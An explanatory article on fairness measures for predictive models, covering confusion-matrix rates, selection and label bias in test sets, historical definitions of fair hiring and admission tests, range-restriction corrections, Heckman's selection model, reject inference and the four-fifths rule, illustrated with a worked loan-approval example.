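# Fairness measures in machine learning and selection bias in the data used to compute them

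## How a fairness measure is computed and what a test set stands for

In machine learning, a fairness measure is a number that compares how a predictive model treats different groups of people. Banks use such models to predict who will repay a loan, and courts use them to predict who will be arrested again. To check whether a model treats two groups alike, an auditor usually picks one rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, calculates it for each group and takes the difference. For most of these rates, the auditor also needs to know what happened to each person. Developers therefore hold back part of their data, including outcomes, when they train a model, and this part is called the test set.

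People get into a test set through some process, such as applying for a loan and having a clerk keep the file. Selection bias arises when that process works differently for different groups, or for people with different outcomes. The test set can then show a difference between groups that does not exist among the people the model will be used on, or hide one that does.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

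Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. The variable A is the applicant's group, which is either group A or group B. Y is the true outcome, with Y=1 if the applicant would repay and Y=0 if not. The model produces a score R, which estimates the chance of repayment. The model's decision, Ŷ, is 1 (approve) if R is at or above a threshold set by the bank and 0 (refuse) otherwise.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group and the bank knows which of them would repay, although no real bank could know this. Sorting each group by outcome and decision gives a table of four counts, called a confusion matrix.

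| | Group A, approve | Group A, refuse | Group B, approve | Group B, refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay (Y=1) | 480 true positives | 120 false negatives | 320 true positives | 80 false negatives |
| Would default (Y=0) | 100 false positives | 300 true negatives | 150 false positives | 450 true negatives |

TP, FN, FP and TN are the four counts, and n is their sum. The usual rates are listed below. The gap is the rate in group B minus the rate in group A.

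| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who would repay | (TP+FN)/n | 0.600 | 0.400 | −0.200 |
| Decision rate: share the model approves | (TP+FP)/n | 0.580 | 0.470 | −0.110 |
| True positive rate: share of repayers the model approves | TP/(TP+FN) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| False positive rate: share of defaulters the model approves | FP/(FP+TN) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
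| Positive predictive value: share of approvals that are right | TP/(TP+FP) | 0.828 | 0.681 | −0.147 |
| Negative predictive value: share of refusals that are right | TN/(TN+FN) | 0.714 | 0.849 | +0.135 |
| Accuracy: share of all decisions that are right | (TP+TN)/n | 0.780 | 0.770 | −0.010 |

Most of the differences between these rates come from their denominators. In group B, the same 320 people are divided by the 400 who would repay to get the true positive rate, and by the 470 whom the model approves to get the positive predictive value. The model approves the same share of repayers in both groups, yet it approves a smaller share of group B overall, and a larger share of its approvals there are mistaken. Because the denominators differ, an auditor needs a fair sample of repayers to estimate the true positive rate and a fair sample of approved applicants to estimate the positive predictive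 value.

Some studies compare groups by subtracting rates and others by dividing them, which can confuse a reader who moves between studies. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) prefer differences, which stay between −1 and 1 and run into division by zero less often. They generated every possible pair of confusion matrices for 56 people, 553,270,671 in all, and found that gaps in the true positive rate and in positive predictive value are more sensitive to an imbalanced base rate than the gap in accuracy is. This is to be expected from the denominators. When few people repay their loans, for example, the true positive rate is calculated from few people.

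The other convention is what "positive" means. In the loan example, a positive is good for the applicant. In a court's risk score, it is usually a prediction of re-arrest, which is bad for the defendant. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied a system that predicts which students at an Ontario college will finish their programmes. A positive in that system is a prediction of success, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts.

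### The people a test set stands for

The bank cares about everyone who will apply. These people are the target population, which in the example is the 2,000 applicants in the table. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) call it the "reference population" in *The Fragility of Fairness* and point out that somebody has to choose it. For a hiring model, it could be the people who apply to one firm or everyone who applies for similar jobs, and the choice can decide the result. If women know not to apply to a certain firm, an audit of its actual applicants may find nothing wrong.

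The letter S records who made it into the test set: S=1 for a person who is in it and S=0 for everyone else. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use the same letter to separate the selected source population from the full target population. For a group a, the claim about fairness concerns

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a),

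but the auditor can only calculate

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a, S=1).

The two agree if repayers in that group are equally likely to be in the test set whether the model approves or refuses them. No one can check this from the test set alone, because the people with S=0 are missing from it. The problem is hard for lenders to avoid, since they learn about repayment only from people who got a loan (known as "selective labels").

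A test set that matches its target population can still show unequal rates across groups. Pfohl and colleagues prove that even the best possible model will in general perform unequally across groups whose data differ, however large the dataset. A representative test set only ensures that the measured gap matches the gap in the population, apart from sampling error.

### Three kinds of selection

Selection is random when every applicant has the same chance of entering the test set. If the bank draws 100 people at random from each group's 1,000, it should expect about 48 true positives, 12 false negatives, 10 false positives and 30 true negatives in group A. Apart from luck, each count shrinks by the same factor, so the rates don't change. Statisticians say that the data on everyone else are missing completely at random. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook chapter on missing data,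 gives the example of readings lost because a weighing scale's battery runs out.

Selection can also depend on recorded facts. Perhaps the bank has put the files of its city branches in order but only a tenth of its rural ones. Rural applicants are then scarce in the test set, but the branch is on every application, and within a branch every file had the same chance. This is the assumption that data are missing at random: given the recorded facts, whether the bank recorded an outcome does not depend on the outcome. In symbols,

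P(S=1 | Y, recorded facts) = P(S=1 | recorded facts).

Many newcomers misunderstand the name, because the assumption allows very uneven selection. The bank must be able to see the source of the unevenness and correct for it, for example by counting each rural applicant ten times (reweighting).

Selection is hard to handle when it depends on the outcome even after accounting for the recorded facts. For example, borrowers who default may move away and drop out of the bank's records, and nothing on the application form predicts which of them will. Such data are called missing not at random. The textbook chapter suggests looking for more data on why records go missing or testing how much the results change under different assumptions.

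Researchers sometimes select on the outcome deliberately. Suppose an auditor of the loan model picks 250 repayers and 250 defaulters from each group, so that the test set is balanced. The decision rate is then 0.525 in both groups, and the 11-point gap disappears. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) reports a similar effect in practice. Averaged over eight methods for reducing unfairness, the gap in decision rates was 138.4% larger on randomly drawn test sets than on balanced ones. An auditor who chose the proportions can correct for them afterwards, but a bank that has lost touch with its defaulters can't, because it doesn't know the proportions.

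These distinctions go back to Rubin (1976), who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. Missing at random is necessary but not quite sufficient. Likelihood-based methods, for instance, also need the parameters of the missingness process to be distinct from those the analyst wants to estimate. In *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, Mealli and Rubin (2015) later distinguished data being missing at random in the one dataset at hand from the stricter condition that the process always behaves this way. They noted that neither is in general a statement about conditional independence. The plain version above is enough for the loan table.

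Whether data count as randomly missing also depends on which facts the analyst takes into account, including group membership. *Fairness without Imputation* (2021) proves this with two groups of equal size. In one, a yes-or-no feature is "yes" for 10% of people and missing for 10%. In the other, both figures are 90%. Missingness is completely random within each group, but when the groups are pooled, 41% of people have a "yes" that is missing, whereas independence would give 25%. The paper also constructs the reverse case, in which missingness looks completely random in the pooled data but is not completely random within either group.

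### Missing people and wrong answers

Selection bias concerns who is in the test set. Label bias is error in the recorded outcome, Y, that differs by group. In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) treat the two as separate problems, either of which can distort an estimate of performance.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example of label bias. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients who needed extra help, but it predicted the cost of their care rather than how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally ill White patients. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among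 those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Adding more patients to the data would not have fixed the problem, because the algorithm would still have been predicting cost.

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) illustrates selection bias with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The data behind its risk model relied heavily on tips from citizens. Favier and colleagues think it plausible, but do not claim to have shown, that people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch nationals for the same offence. If so, the records could have been accurate about everyone in them and still have overstated fraud among foreigners, because Dutch offenders were missing.

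They also give each bias a formula. Label bias flips some recorded outcomes, with a probability that depends on group and true outcome. For an applicant with features x in group a, the recorded chance of repayment becomes

P(recorded Y=1 | x, a) = (1 − u)·P(Y=1 | x, a) + v·P(Y=0 | x, a),

where u is the share of that group's repayers whom the bank records as defaulters and v the share of its defaulters whom it records as repayers. Selection bias leaves each recorded outcome alone and drops people. It multiplies the odds of repayment in group a by

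δ = P(S=1 | Y=1, A=a) / P(S=1 | Y=0, A=a).

If the bank keeps the files of all the repayers in group B but only half the defaulters, δ is 2. The odds of repayment rise from 400:600 to 400:300, and the base rate appears to be 0.571 when it is actually 0.400.

Real errors can be more complicated than these formulas, which let the bias depend only on group and outcome. Different kinds of error can also be hard to tell apart. If the bank has lost the files for 80 of the 320 true positives in group B, it counts 240 true positives and 80 false negatives, a true positive rate of 0.75. If it has kept the files but wrongly entered those 80 loans as defaults, it gets the same counts and the same rate. In both cases the bank sees a gap of −0.05 that does not exist in the target population. The false positive rate does differ, at 0.25 with lost files and 230/680, or 0.34, with wrong entries, but an auditor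 who does not know the true false positive rate cannot use this difference to tell which error occurred.

Petersen and colleagues warn that systematic label errors are undetectable when the test set shares them with the training data. The gap between groups measured on such labels can even shrink while the gap on correct labels grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes experiments with models that outline regions in photographs. The researchers deliberately corrupted the labels and kept a clean copy. As they raised corruption from 50% to 75%, the gap fell from 11.4% to 10.0% on the corrupted labels but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% on the clean ones.

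Both problems are common in the data researchers use to develop their methods. Fawkes and colleagues counted selection bias in 85% of the benchmark datasets they examined and a doubtful stand-in for the true outcome in 69%.

### Sampling error

Even a perfectly random test set gives a slightly different answer each time someone draws one. For a rate p that rests on n people, the standard error, which is the typical size of this wobble, is

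√(p(1 − p)/n).

Group B has 400 repayers and a true positive rate of 0.80, so the standard error is 0.02. With 40 repayers it would be 0.063. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, though this rule is rough for small groups. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, uses the Wilson interval for such rates. For 32 approvals among 40 repayers, that interval runs from 0.65 to 0.90. The gap between two groups' rates is subject to the sampling error in both, so its precision depends largely on the size of the smaller group.

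A tutorial called *Measuring Group Fairness* illustrates this with data on COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in American courts. The score flagged 58% of the 3,175 African-American defendants as likely to reoffend, with an interval of 56% to 59%. It flagged 73% of the Native American defendants, but there were only 11 of them, so the interval was 49% to 100%.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, examined how small a group can be and still provide evidence of a disadvantage. The minimum size depends on how often the model refuses people overall. If it refuses 30% of everyone, a group of 10 needs at least 6 refusals for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If it refuses 90%, a group of 35 reaches that level only if all 35 are refused, and a smaller group can't show a significant disadvantage even if every member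 is refused.

More data reduces only this kind of error. The COMPAS tutorial notes that its intervals assume a representative sample. The defendants came from Broward County, and if they differ from defendants in the rest of Florida, the intervals do not apply to the state as a whole. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) reports that a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points in May 2021. In April, the survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The 95% interval from a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

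They explain the result with an identity. For a population of N people, of whom n respond, the error of the average equals

ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ,

where σ is the spread of the outcome in the population and ρ is the correlation between responding and the outcome. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero. Under biased selection, collecting more responses by the same process shrinks the middle term, but ρ grows to match and the error stays.

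The same is true of the lost files in group B. With a quarter of the files of approved repayers missing, the recorded true positive rate is 0.75 however large the test set is, while the actual rate is 0.80. If the bank has records on 32 repayers, the 95% interval is 0.60 to 0.90, which still contains the actual rate. With records on 3,200, the interval narrows to 0.735 to 0.765 and no longer contains it.

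## Fairness of hiring and admission tests, 1960s to 1980s

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred American employers with 15 or more workers, and universities with federal funding, from discriminating by race. Employers and universities both relied on standardised tests, so psychologists had to work out what made a test unfair. Between 1966 and 1976 they defined most of the measures that computer scientists defined again in the 2010s, as Hutchinson and Mitchell show in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2019).

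Here R is a test score, Ŷ=1 means the applicant was admitted or hired, and Y is later performance, such as first-year grades. Where a rule requires a yes-or-no outcome, Y=1 means performance above a pass mark.

### Rival definitions of a fair test

Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for a group if its predictions of later performance are consistently too high or too low for that group's members. To check, a researcher fits a regression line that predicts grades from scores. The test passes if one line fits every group:

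E(Y | R=r, A=a) = α + βr, with the same α and β for every group a.

Cleary compared students' scores on the SAT, a college admission test, with their grades at three racially integrated colleges. At two of them, the regression lines predicting grades from scores did not differ significantly between Black and White students. At the third, the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, which psychologists call overprediction.

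A single line can still leave a group with few places if its scores are lower on average. Thorndike proposed in 1971 that groups should receive places in proportion to their success. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, the shares admitted should stand in the ratio 50 to 80. This is the constant ratio rule, under which

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) / P(Y=1 | A=a)

must be the same in every group. Cole, in *Bias in Selection* (1973), thought instead about applicants who would succeed if someone let them in. They should have the same chance of admission whichever group they belong to, so the quantity to equalise is the true positive rate,

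P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a).

In the same year Linn described, without recommending it, the reverse condition: equal positive predictive value, P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=a).

The 2,000 loan applicants show how much the results of these rules can differ. The loan table has no scores, so the first row uses the decision instead.

| Rule | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Later measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | Average outcome at each score | 0.828 if approved, 0.286 if refused | 0.681 if approved, 0.151 if refused | Close to calibration within groups (a score means the same chance of success in each) |
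| Thorndike | (TP+FP)/(TP+FN) | 0.967 | 1.175 | None in common use |
| Cole | TP/(TP+FN) | 0.800 | 0.800 | Equal opportunity |
| Linn | TP/(TP+FP) | 0.828 | 0.681 | Predictive parity |

The bank's model satisfies Cole's rule exactly and breaks the other three. Across both groups, 76% of approved applicants would repay, but in group B only 68% would, so a single prediction for both groups is too high for group B and favours it. The model also favours group B under Thorndike's rule, because the group gets 470 loans but has only 400 applicants who would repay.

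Cole calculated how the choice of rule would affect 100 minority and 400 majority applicants competing for 100 places. In one case the two groups share a regression line, but only 31% of the minority applicants could succeed, against 50% of the majority. A college that admits the applicants with the best predicted performance, as Cleary's definition suggests, admits 4.5% of the minority applicants. Thorndike's rule raises this to 13.3% and Cole's to 16.4%. In another case the test predicts less well for the minority. A college that admits by predicted performance then admits no minority applicants, although 15.9% of them could succeed. Under Cole's rule it admits 17% of the minority applicants, and the success rate among everyone admitted falls from 0.81 to 0.75.

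Darlington had already put several rules into a common form in 1971, using the correlations between group, score and outcome. Suppose that group and outcome have a correlation of 0.2, and score and outcome one of 0.5. The rules then allow very different correlations between group and score:

- Cleary's rule: ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y) = 0.4
- Thorndike's rule: ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) = 0.2
- No link between group and score once the outcome is known: ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y) = 0.1
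- No link between group and score at all: ρ(A,R) = 0

The third condition resembles equalized odds and the fourth resembles statistical parity, though Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the matches are exact only for normally distributed variables. Darlington proved that the first two conditions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ in outcome. As a test predicts less accurately, the first condition allows it to correlate more strongly with group membership, while the third requires a weaker correlation. Darlington concluded that an institution should decide openly how much predicted performance it would give up to admit more members of a particular group.

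In 1976, Petersen and Novick added a definition of fairness now called equalized odds, but work on such definitions nearly stopped soon afterwards. Nobody had found a way to choose between them. In 1978, American regulators adopted the four-fifths rule, a simpler comparison of hiring rates.

### Grades exist only for the students who got in

All of these rules except equal admission rates need Y, and a college learns first-year grades only for students who enrol. Suppose the bank lends according to its model. In group B it sees 320 repayers and 150 defaulters, but doesn't learn whether the 530 people it refused would have repaid. It can still calculate Linn's quantity, 320/470. But Cole's quantity comes out as 320/320, or 1, as it would for any group and any model that decided the loans. Thorndike's ratio has the same problem, because its denominator includes refused applicants who would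 have repaid. Cole got round this by assuming that the distribution of scores and performance among all applicants was known from past experience.

Cleary's rule is less affected by selection, at least when a college admits on the test score R alone. Grades are then missing at random given R, so the regression line fitted to admitted students also applies to the other applicants, provided that the relation is linear and continues unchanged below the cutoff.

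The condition fails if the college also considers something the researcher cannot see. For example, a law school might mark a test and an essay from 0 to 10. First-year performance is the sum of the two marks in both groups, and essay marks are spread evenly at every test score. The school admits applicants from group A with a total of at least 12 and applicants from group B with a total of at least 10. Among admitted students with 6 on the test, essay marks run from 6 to 10 in group A and average 8, while in group B they run from 4 to 10 and average 7. A researcher who has only the test scores will find that group A's line overpredicts group B's performance by one point at every test score. Yet among all applicants with the same test score, the two groups would perform equally well.

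In 1983, Linn applied the standard formulas for selection to studies of predictive bias. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, cite that work for the warning that unequal selection can hopelessly confound comparisons between demographic groups. Linn and Hastings (1984), in *Group differentiated prediction*, studied Black and White students at 30 law schools. They showed that selection on variables missing from the regression can produce overprediction, and a statistical adjustment for selection essentially removed it from their data. Studies of enrolled students had often found overprediction, which many psychologists read as evidence that tests favoured minorities. The law school results give a reason to doubt that reading, although the adjustment is reliable only if its assumptions hold.

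### How selection shrinks a correlation

Many studies compared groups by the correlation between score and performance, which psychologists call the test's validity. Selecting people by score changes this correlation even when it leaves the regression line unchanged.

Let ρ be the correlation among all applicants, and measure R and Y in units that give each a standard deviation of 1. The regression line then has slope ρ, and the scatter around it has variance 1 − ρ². Now admit only people with high scores, so that the standard deviation of R falls from 1 to v. The slope and the scatter stay as they were, but the variance of Y falls to ρ²v² + 1 − ρ². A correlation equals the slope times the standard deviation of R divided by that of Y, so among those admitted it is

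r = ρv / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²v²).

Suppose the test is equally valid in both groups, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 among applicants. If selection halves the spread of scores in group B (v = 0.5), the correlation there drops to 0.28. If it leaves 80% of the spread in group A (v = 0.8), the correlation there drops to 0.42. A researcher who sees only those admitted finds a correlation 0.14 lower in group B than in group A, although the two are equal among applicants. Range restriction, the reduction in spread caused by selection, affects the groups unequally because a common cutoff removes more of the group with lower scores and leaves its admitted members bunched more tightly above the cutoff.

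*Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings* (Roth, Le and colleagues, 2014) checked this on real applicants and then by simulation. Among 277,262 people who took the ACT, another college admission test, admitting the top 60% would reduce the spread of scores to 74% of its original size for White applicants and 64% for Black applicants. Applicants for three kinds of job mostly showed the same pattern. The simulations used 5,000 or a million applicants, of whom 10% or 20% were Black, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. The test was equally valid for both groups, but their average scores differed by 0.63 to 1 standard deviation.

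The simulated correlation was 0.26 for White and 0.21 for Black employees when the true validity was 0.40, average scores differed by 0.72 standard deviations and half the applicants were hired. Across the main scenarios, the false difference between the two correlations was usually between 0.03 and 0.07. An earlier meta-analysis by Berry and colleagues had found differences of 0.03 in real employment studies, 0.04 in education studies and 0.17 in military studies. Range restriction alone could account for the first two differences but not the third. The simulated employers hired strictly from the top of the test ranking, which many real employers do not do, so real data from those employers would show less restriction.

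When Roth and colleagues built in a true difference of 0.05 in favour of White applicants, it looked like 0.08 after selection. A true difference of 0.05 in the other direction looked like 0.02.

Range restriction can also conceal bias in Cleary's sense. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, argue that the long record of finding equal slopes is weak evidence that the slopes are equal, because restricted scores, unreliable measurements and small minority samples make differences hard to detect. They recalculated the statistical power of a well-known study of 17,020 White and 1,212 African American workers. On their assumptions about reliability and range restriction, the study had about a 10% chance of detecting a slope difference of the size seen in its data.

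### Correcting for range restriction

A researcher who knows v can run the formula backwards:

ρ = r / √(r² + v²(1 − r²)).

The correction for range restriction needs only the spread of scores among all applicants, which a college usually has. Pearson published the correction in 1903, and Lawley extended it to many variables in the 1940s. It assumes that the relation between score and performance is a straight line, that the scatter around the line is the same at every score, and that selection used only this score.

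Dunbar and Linn simulated a failure of the last assumption. Score and performance had a correlation of 0.60 in the full population, but selection used a third variable closely related to the score. Among the selected half, the correlation was 0.41. The formula above raised it only to 0.54, while a version that used the true selection variable gave 0.59. Failures of the other two assumptions also distort the corrected value. It is too low if the line flattens at high scores, and it tends to be too high if the scatter narrows there.

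Researchers disagreed about how well corrections for range restriction work. Novick and Thayer (1969), in *An Investigation of the Accuracy of the Pearson Selection Formulas*, judged them unsatisfactory even for moderate selection. Linn, Harnisch and Dunbar (1981), in *Corrections for range restriction*, found them better than no correction, though they still tended to give values that were too low. The later simulations that Dunbar and Linn review mostly support the second view, because hidden selection variables are common and lower the estimate. Correction also makes the estimate less precise. When selection has halved the spread of scores, a sample of 100 needs about 117 more people before the corrected correlation is as precise as the uncorrected one.

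The correction has to use each group's own v when groups are compared. Roth and colleagues simulated a test with a validity of 0.30 in both groups. Selection reduced the observed correlations to 0.20 for White and 0.15 for Black employees. Separate corrections brought both back to 0.30, but a single correction using the pooled spread gave 0.32 and 0.25. They began the study after learning that a well-known organisation used the pooled correction.

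### Unequal error rates from an unbiased test

Even with complete data, a test that treats individuals identically can have different error rates for different groups. Identical treatment here means that two people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) prove in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* that such a test's error rates will differ between groups that differ in average ability and face the same cutoff.

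Their small example has two levels of ability, both high enough for the job. In both groups, people at the lower level fail the test 16% of the time and people at the higher level fail 2% of the time. In one group 80% of people are at the lower level, so its rate of wrong rejections is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 13%. In the other group 80% are at the higher level, and the rate is 5%. The rates differ because suitable people in the first group are more often close to the cutoff, where a bad day is enough to fail them.

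When two groups' abilities are normally distributed with equal spread, the group with the higher average always has the higher true positive rate and positive predictive value. It also has the higher false positive rate, because its unsuitable members are nearer the cutoff. Borsboom and colleagues simulated groups one standard deviation apart and found true positive rates that differed by 5 to 10 percentage points. For less reliable tests, positive predictive values differed by as much as 20 points.

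An auditor therefore cannot tell from such a gap alone whether the test is biased, the sample is biased or the groups differ in ability. Separate cutoffs for each group could remove some of the gaps, but then people with equal scores would get different decisions. Borsboom and colleagues prefer to make the test more precise around the cutoff, where most errors occur. They also point out that applicants to the same university tend to be similar in ability, which makes a test less reliable among them than in the general population.

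### Two ways to handle the missing outcomes

The adjustment that Linn and Hastings used came from the economist James Heckman, who published it in 1979. Heckman's model has one equation for the outcome and another for selection:

Y = α + βR + e,

S = 1 if γW + u > 0.

W stands for the recorded facts that influence selection, which may include R, and e and u stand for everything unrecorded. If e and u are correlated, the people selected have unusual values of e. An applicant admitted despite a weak record probably had some unrecorded strength, and that strength may improve their grades as well. When e and u are jointly normal, the average outcome among those selected is

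E(Y | R, W, S=1) = α + βR + c·λ(γW),

where λ is the normal density divided by the cumulative normal probability, and c reflects how strongly e and u move together. The analyst first estimates γ from everyone, selected or not, and works out λ for each person. The second step is an ordinary regression of Y on R and λ among those selected.

The method thus needs records on rejected applicants but not their outcomes. Unlike a correction that assumes data are missing at random, it allows selection to depend on unrecorded causes of the outcome. However, it relies on the normal distribution and on a correct list of the facts that determine selection. It also works poorly unless something in W affects selection without directly affecting the outcome, because otherwise λ nearly duplicates the score.

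Dunbar and Linn tested Heckman's adjustment for selection on simulated data with a true slope of 0.60. With half the population selected, ordinary regression gave 0.53 and Heckman's method gave 0.60. With a tenth selected, ordinary regression was further off, at 0.41, and Heckman's method was also less reliable, giving 0.72 with a standard error of 0.24.

Lenders developed a more practical answer called reject inference, in which they estimate how refused applicants would have repaid and add them to the data. Suppose a bank's old rules approved 120 of 200 applicants from group B in one band of credit scores, and 90 of the 120 repaid. The simplest method assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the score band, so 75% of the 80 refused applicants, or 60 people, would have repaid. Reweighting the approved applicants gives the same repayment rate.

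A loan officer may have refused those 80 for reasons the score does not capture. In another method, parcelling, the analyst therefore chooses a higher default rate for them. If their default rate is one and a half times that of the approved applicants, only 50 of them would have repaid.

The choice of assumption changes the fairness measure. If a new model approves the same 120 people and refuses the same 80, its true positive rate in this band is 90/150, or 0.60, under the first assumption and 90/140, or 0.64, under the second. Without any assumption about the 80, an analyst could report only that the rate lies between 0.53 and 1. The repayment records of the 120 borrowers cannot narrow that range. The bank would need outside evidence, such as how the refused applicants repaid other lenders, or would have to lend to some of the people it used to refuse.

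## Comparing rates of favourable decisions and the treatment of similar people, 1978 to 2013

Most of the definitions from the 1970s require a college or employer to know how rejected applicants would have performed. The rule that American regulators adopted in 1978 avoids this problem because it requires only the number of applicants and hires in each group.

### The four-fifths rule

Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines (EEOC, 1978), an employer divides each group's hiring rate by the highest group's rate. A result below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". In the loan example the ratio is 0.470/0.580, or 0.81, so the model narrowly passes. If it had refused seven more people in group B, the ratio would have been 0.798 and the model would have failed.

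Failing does not settle the matter. An employer may keep a test with an adverse impact after validating it, which means showing that it predicts or reflects performance in the job. Regulators can also depart from the 0.8 line. They may object to a higher ratio if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and they may excuse a lower one if it comes from too few people. The standard error of the gap in the loan example is

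√(0.58 × 0.42/1000 + 0.47 × 0.53/1000) = 0.022,

so the gap of −0.11 is about five standard errors from zero, and a regulator could object to it even though the model passes. Suppose instead that a bank approves 5 of 10 applicants from group A and 3 of 10 from group B. The ratio is only 0.60, but the gap is less than one standard error from zero.

The guidelines lost their official backing in 2026. In June the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US government, concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Justice Department said they had pressured employers to discriminate by race, since employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their intent. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Under the statute, employers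 can still be liable for practices that look neutral but have a disparate impact on a group, as Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) points out. Seyfarth also reported in July that the EEOC planned to stop requiring employers to keep the records used to calculate the ratio. The ratio is still common outside federal enforcement, for instance in the audits of hiring software that New York City requires.

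### From hiring rates to a measure of a model

Computer scientists took up these comparisons thirty years after the guidelines. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini published *Discrimination-aware data mining* in 2008, and its title became the name of a small field. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) describes the field's two aims as finding signs of discrimination in records of past decisions and building models that would not repeat it. Researchers tried to achieve the second aim by editing the records before training, adding a constraint to the training, or changing the finished model. They needed a number that an algorithm could move towards a target, so they used a comparison designed for employers to measure models.

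The two commonest versions are

statistical parity difference = P(Ŷ=1 | group B) − P(Ŷ=1 | group A),

disparate impact ratio = P(Ŷ=1 | group B) / P(Ŷ=1 | group A).

Statistical parity holds when the difference is 0 or, equivalently, when the ratio is 1. For the loan model, the difference is −0.11 and the ratio is 0.81. Žliobaitė calls the two measures "mean difference" and "impact ratio" and subtracts in the opposite order, so in that survey a positive difference means the protected group does worse.

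The two measures can give opposite results about which of two models is less equal, for example when one model approves few people and the other approves most.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| Lenient model | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.89 |

The lenient model has the larger difference, but the strict model has the worse ratio and fails the four-fifths rule. This happens because the ratio equals 1 plus the difference divided by group A's approval rate, so the same difference lowers the ratio more when approvals are rare. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap is 100 loans under the lenient model and 50 under the strict model. But under the strict model, members of group B are only half as likely to be approved as members of group A.

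The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. The loan model refuses 42% of group A and 53% of group B. Dividing the lower refusal rate by the higher gives 0.79, which would fail a four-fifths test, although the approval rates pass. The difference between the two groups' rates is 11 percentage points in both cases.

Žliobaitė compared the measures on artificial data with a known amount of discrimination. Each dataset had 10,000 people with random scores. In a chosen share of the data, the highest scores then went to the favoured group and the lowest to the protected group. When 10% of people got a favourable decision and 90% belonged to the protected group, the ratios indicated strong discrimination in data that contained almost none. When 90% of people got a favourable decision and 90% belonged to the protected group, the difference in rates stayed near zero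 even when discrimination was close to the maximum.

Arithmetic explains the second result. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants belong to group B and the bank has 900 loans to give. Even if it approves all 100 members of group A, 800 loans go to group B, so the difference in approval rates is only −0.11. Žliobaitė therefore recommends dividing the difference by the largest one possible at the same overall approval rate, which gives −1 in this case. The loan model in the running example also has a difference of −0.11, but its 1,050 approvals could have gone to all of group A and just 50 people in group B, a difference of −0.95, so its normalised difference is −0.12.

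### Comparing people within strata

An overall gap can arise because the groups apply for different things. Suppose the bank approves small loans more readily than large ones, and group B asks for more large loans. The table shows two ways the bank could have reached its 470 approvals in group B.

| | Group A | Group B, first version | Group B, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans approved | 532 of 760 (70%) | 378 of 540 (70%) | 308 of 400 (77%) |
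| Large loans approved | 48 of 240 (20%) | 92 of 460 (20%) | 162 of 600 (27%) |
| All loans approved | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | 470 of 1,000 (47%) |

In the first version the gap vanishes once the auditor compares people who asked for the same size of loan. In the second it reverses: group B does better by 7 points on both small and large loans, yet worse by 11 points overall. (Statisticians know such reversals as Simpson's paradox.)

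Conditional parity requires equal approval rates within each stratum, such as a loan size. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders proposed a way in 2013 to turn this into a single number, which Žliobaitė's survey sets out. They split the overall gap into an explained and an unexplained part. With z standing for a stratum, the explained part is

Σ p*(z) × [P(z | group B) − P(z | group A)],

where p*(z) is the average of the two groups' approval rates in that stratum. In the second version p* is 0.735 for small loans and 0.235 for large ones. The explained part is 0.735 × (0.40 − 0.76) + 0.235 × (0.60 − 0.24), or −0.18. Subtracting this from the overall gap of −0.11 leaves an unexplained gap of +0.07, in favour of group B.

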